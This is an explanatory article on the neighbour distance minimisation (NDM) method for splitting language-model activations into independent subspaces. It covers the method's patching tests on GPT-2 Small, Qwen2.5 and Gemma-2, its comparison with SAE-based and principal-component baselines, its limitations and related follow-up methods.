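For example, suppose two Gaussian neurons each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Rotating the axes by 45° gives coordinates with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. Neighbour distances are proportional to standard deviations here, so their sum falls from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1.34 + 0.45 = 1.79, in relative units. The rotation also reduces the total correlation from 0.74 bits to 0.

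The idea is older than its use in language models. In *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances*, Póczos and Lőrincz (2005) also searched for independent subspaces by estimating entropies from distances between neighbours, and they tested the approach in simulations. Huang and Hahn don't cite this work.

Huang and Hahn call their argument heuristic, and it has several gaps. One is that the entropy estimate depends on the logarithm of each distance, while NDM averages the distances themselves. Halving every distance in a 32-dimensional subspace lowers its estimated entropy by 32 bits, whether the average distance was 100 or 1. But the average distance falls by 50 in the first case and by 0.5 in the second, so NDM gives more weight to subspaces with large values. They tried using logarithms, but this didn't improve the results.

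Estimating mutual information is also difficult in subspaces of this size. If the bias shrinks as N^(−1/D), increasing the sample from 1,000 to 410,000 activations reduces it by only about 9% for two 32-dimensional subspaces. NDM could therefore underestimate the mutual information and fail to merge subspaces that depend on each other. The merging step also checks only pairs of subspaces, so it could miss a dependence like the exclusive-or.

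Even so, the estimated mutual information between subspaces fell considerably during training, so we can be more confident that NDM reduced dependence than that little remains.

### Testing the subspaces in GPT-2 Small

Earlier researchers traced how GPT-2 Small solves two tasks, so their findings can be used to test whether NDM's subspaces match quantities the model uses. One task uses the sentence in which John hands milk to Mary. In the other, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

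Huang and Hahn tested five quantities from these tasks. They chose layers where the model had finished writing a quantity to the residual stream but hadn't yet used it. If they had made the cut at an earlier layer, a later attention head might have written the original information again and hidden the cut's effect.

They patched one subspace at a time with its value from a prompt in which the quantity was different, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. To measure how concentrated the effects were, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

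G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

Δᵢ is the effect of patching subspace i, and S is the number of subspaces. (This Δ is the effect of a single cut, not a functional interaction.) The coefficient is 0 if all effects are equal and (S − 1)/S if only one subspace has an effect. Huang and Hahn consider values above 0.6 satisfactory.

For the starting year, patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the total probability of valid years by about 30 percentage points. The next largest effect was 5 points, and the other eleven subspaces were each below 2 points. The Gini coefficient of these effects is 0.72.

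A large subspace could get a high score just by containing most of the layer's information. Huang and Hahn therefore repeated the calculation with each effect divided by the subspace's number of dimensions, and again with each effect divided by the subspace's variance.

The strongest baseline, called "Feature", builds subspaces from an SAE. It groups dictionary entries with similar directions, reconstructs activations from one group at a time, and takes the main directions of those reconstructions as a subspace. Before adding each subspace, it removes the directions that earlier subspaces cover, so the subspaces are orthogonal.

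The table gives the original Gini coefficient, then the coefficients adjusted for dimension and for variance.

| Quantity | NDM | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.60 |
| Subject's position, layer 6 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.61, 0.41, 0.67 |
| Subject's position, layer 8 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.38 | 0.73, 0.39, 0.54 |
| Subject's name, layer 8 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.31, 0.54 |
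| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.56, 0.61 |
| Average of all 15 scores | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Subspaces made from principal components averaged 0.38 when the components with the most variance went into the smallest subspaces, and 0.32 when they went into the largest. A random rotation and the original coordinates both averaged 0.21.

NDM scored lower than Feature on the unadjusted scores for both quantities in layer 8. Averaged over all five quantities, the unadjusted scores are almost the same, 0.69 for NDM and 0.68 for Feature. NDM's lead comes from the adjusted scores, where it averages 0.71 to Feature's 0.42 after adjusting for dimension and 0.74 to 0.59 after adjusting for variance. This suggests that Feature often concentrated the effect in a large subspace, which probably contained other information too.

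NDM also did worse on the variance-adjusted score for the subject's position in layer 8, where one set of principal components reached 0.51. The subspace with the largest effect there has very large values at the end-of-text token. Those values probably inflate its variance, so dividing by the variance makes its effect look small.

### How robust is the lead?

Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings for NDM and chose the one with the highest average on the same five tests, so 0.71 is somewhat optimistic. However, the 24 combinations averaged 0.63, and 22 scored above 0.56. The Feature baseline was also the best of 13 versions, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

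The choice of text had a larger effect. NDM learned the subspaces from MiniPile, a varied collection of documents. When Huang and Hahn used OpenWebText instead, which resembles GPT-2's training data, the best average fell to 0.61, and the lowest of six was 0.54. They compared the scores but not the subspaces, so it isn't clear whether a researcher who used different text would name the same subspace in an explanation.

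The Gini coefficient tests only whether one quantity is concentrated in one subspace. It doesn't show that the subspace contains nothing else, or that the concentration found on average holds for every prompt.

### What the subspaces contain

To find out what a subspace represents on one input, Huang and Hahn searched about 1.2 million recorded activations for those pointing in nearly the same direction within that subspace. They then looked for what the corresponding texts had in common.

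For example, at the token "a" in "under a different licence", one subspace of layer 4 indicated the current token and another the previous token, "under". A third indicated a position of about 118 in the text, and a fourth the topic of licences and permission. The four subspaces usually represented the same kinds of information on other inputs, so a researcher doesn't need to interpret each one from scratch for every prompt.

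The rest of the layer divides less cleanly. Five of the layer's eleven subspaces represent the most recent tokens in slightly different ways, and together they take up 512 of its 768 dimensions. Since they represent the same few tokens, they probably still depend on one another. Another subspace indicates whether an uncommon token has occurred before, but otherwise indicates the current token. Huang and Hahn found no clear interpretation for two subspaces in layer 4 and four of the thirteen in layer 9.

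The subspace that carried the starting year, 32, in the war example also stores other tokens. On ordinary text, it held whatever token the model had copied from the text following an earlier occurrence of the current token, such as "activities" or part of a name. Labeling it "starting year" in general is therefore misleading.

### Knowledge from the prompt and stored knowledge

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. They used prompts with a false statement, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", followed by the same sentence left unfinished. A model can complete it with "Literature", using the prompt, or with "Physics", using what it learned during training.

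Each patch used activations from one of two altered prompts:

- In one, an invented name replaced Max Planck in both places. The model can still copy "Literature", but it has no stored knowledge about the invented person.
- In the other, the invented name replaced only the first mention. The model still knows about Max Planck, but the false statement is no longer about him.

Qwen normally gave the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. Patching one 256-dimensional subspace of its 1,536-dimensional layer 11 activation from the first altered prompt raised this to 100%, as did patching the whole activation. Patching the same subspace from the second altered prompt changed almost nothing. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only the use of knowledge from the prompt.

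Gemma also had subspaces that responded mainly to one of the two alterations. With random rotations, principal components or the original coordinates, subspaces that had a large effect under one alteration tended to have a large effect under the other.

These results suggest that a researcher could use separate cuts to learn why a model answered "Literature" instead of "Physics". But nobody has traced the full mechanism in these models, and Huang and Hahn avoid claiming that the subspaces contain the two kinds of knowledge. A subspace might instead indicate that a name appears twice, which could trigger copying. Huang and Hahn also patched every token position at once, so the experiment doesn't show where in the sentence the information mattered.

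### Avoiding unused routes

Huang and Hahn give three reasons why the subspace illusion that Makelov and colleagues described shouldn't seriously affect their results. NDM chooses subspaces for low dependence on one another, not for a large effect on the output. They patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer problems than inside an MLP. They also checked what the subspaces represented on ordinary text.

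The first reason is the strongest. In the earlier two-coordinate example, coordinate 1 varied and coordinate 2 was always 0. Let δ be the average neighbour distance along coordinate 1. Splitting along the original axes gives distances of δ and 0, a total of δ, while splitting along the diagonals gives 0.71δ twice, a total of 1.41δ. NDM minimises this total, so it would select the original axes and avoid the misleading diagonal.

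In a real model, the protection is weaker the more the subspaces still depend on one another. Patching only one of the five subspaces for recent tokens could still produce combinations that rarely occur naturally. Huang and Hahn don't measure how far their patched activations were from natural ones. Using the residual stream doesn't fully prevent the problem either, since Tanyel and Ayvaz found excess effects there when they trained directions to change the output.

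### Was it independence that helped?

The comparison with a random rotation is good evidence that NDM finds useful subspaces, because both methods used orthogonal subspaces of the same sizes and NDM's average score was more than three times as high. The principal-component baselines also used these sizes, but the Feature baseline used different ones, with seven to nine subspaces per layer compared with NDM's eleven to thirteen.

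The improvement is harder to attribute to independence, because NDM also favours subspaces in which activations form tight clusters or lines, and this structure might be why the subspaces match the model's variables. Principal components are uncorrelated, yet their effects were much less concentrated, so removing correlations wasn't enough.

Low dependence doesn't seem to be enough either. In Qwen, many blocks of the original coordinates already had low mutual information with one another, but patching them didn't separate the two kinds of knowledge. In layer 9 of GPT-2, the subspaces that were hardest to interpret tended to be quite independent of the others.

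A more direct test would compare many partitions with the same number and sizes of subspaces and check whether those with less mutual information had more concentrated effects. The 24 versions of NDM can't settle this, because changing the merging threshold also changed the number and size of the subspaces. Researchers would also have to patch subspaces in pairs to check whether their effects are additive.

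### Successors

Huang and Hahn published the work at ICLR 2026 with the same GPT-2 scores. No other team appears to have repeated the tests, but several have developed related methods that also treat features as multidimensional.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) models an activation as the sum of a few active features, each with its own subspace. Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses a similar idea in its block-sparse featurizers for vision models and reports that most concepts in those models are multidimensional. NDM instead uses every subspace to describe every activation, even when a subspace has nothing relevant to represent.

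NDM also applies one partition to all inputs. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into local regions, each with its own few directions of variation. This approach could suit subspaces whose meaning changes with the input, such as the one that indicates repetition only when a token has occurred before. An explanation would then have to give both an activation's region and its position within it.
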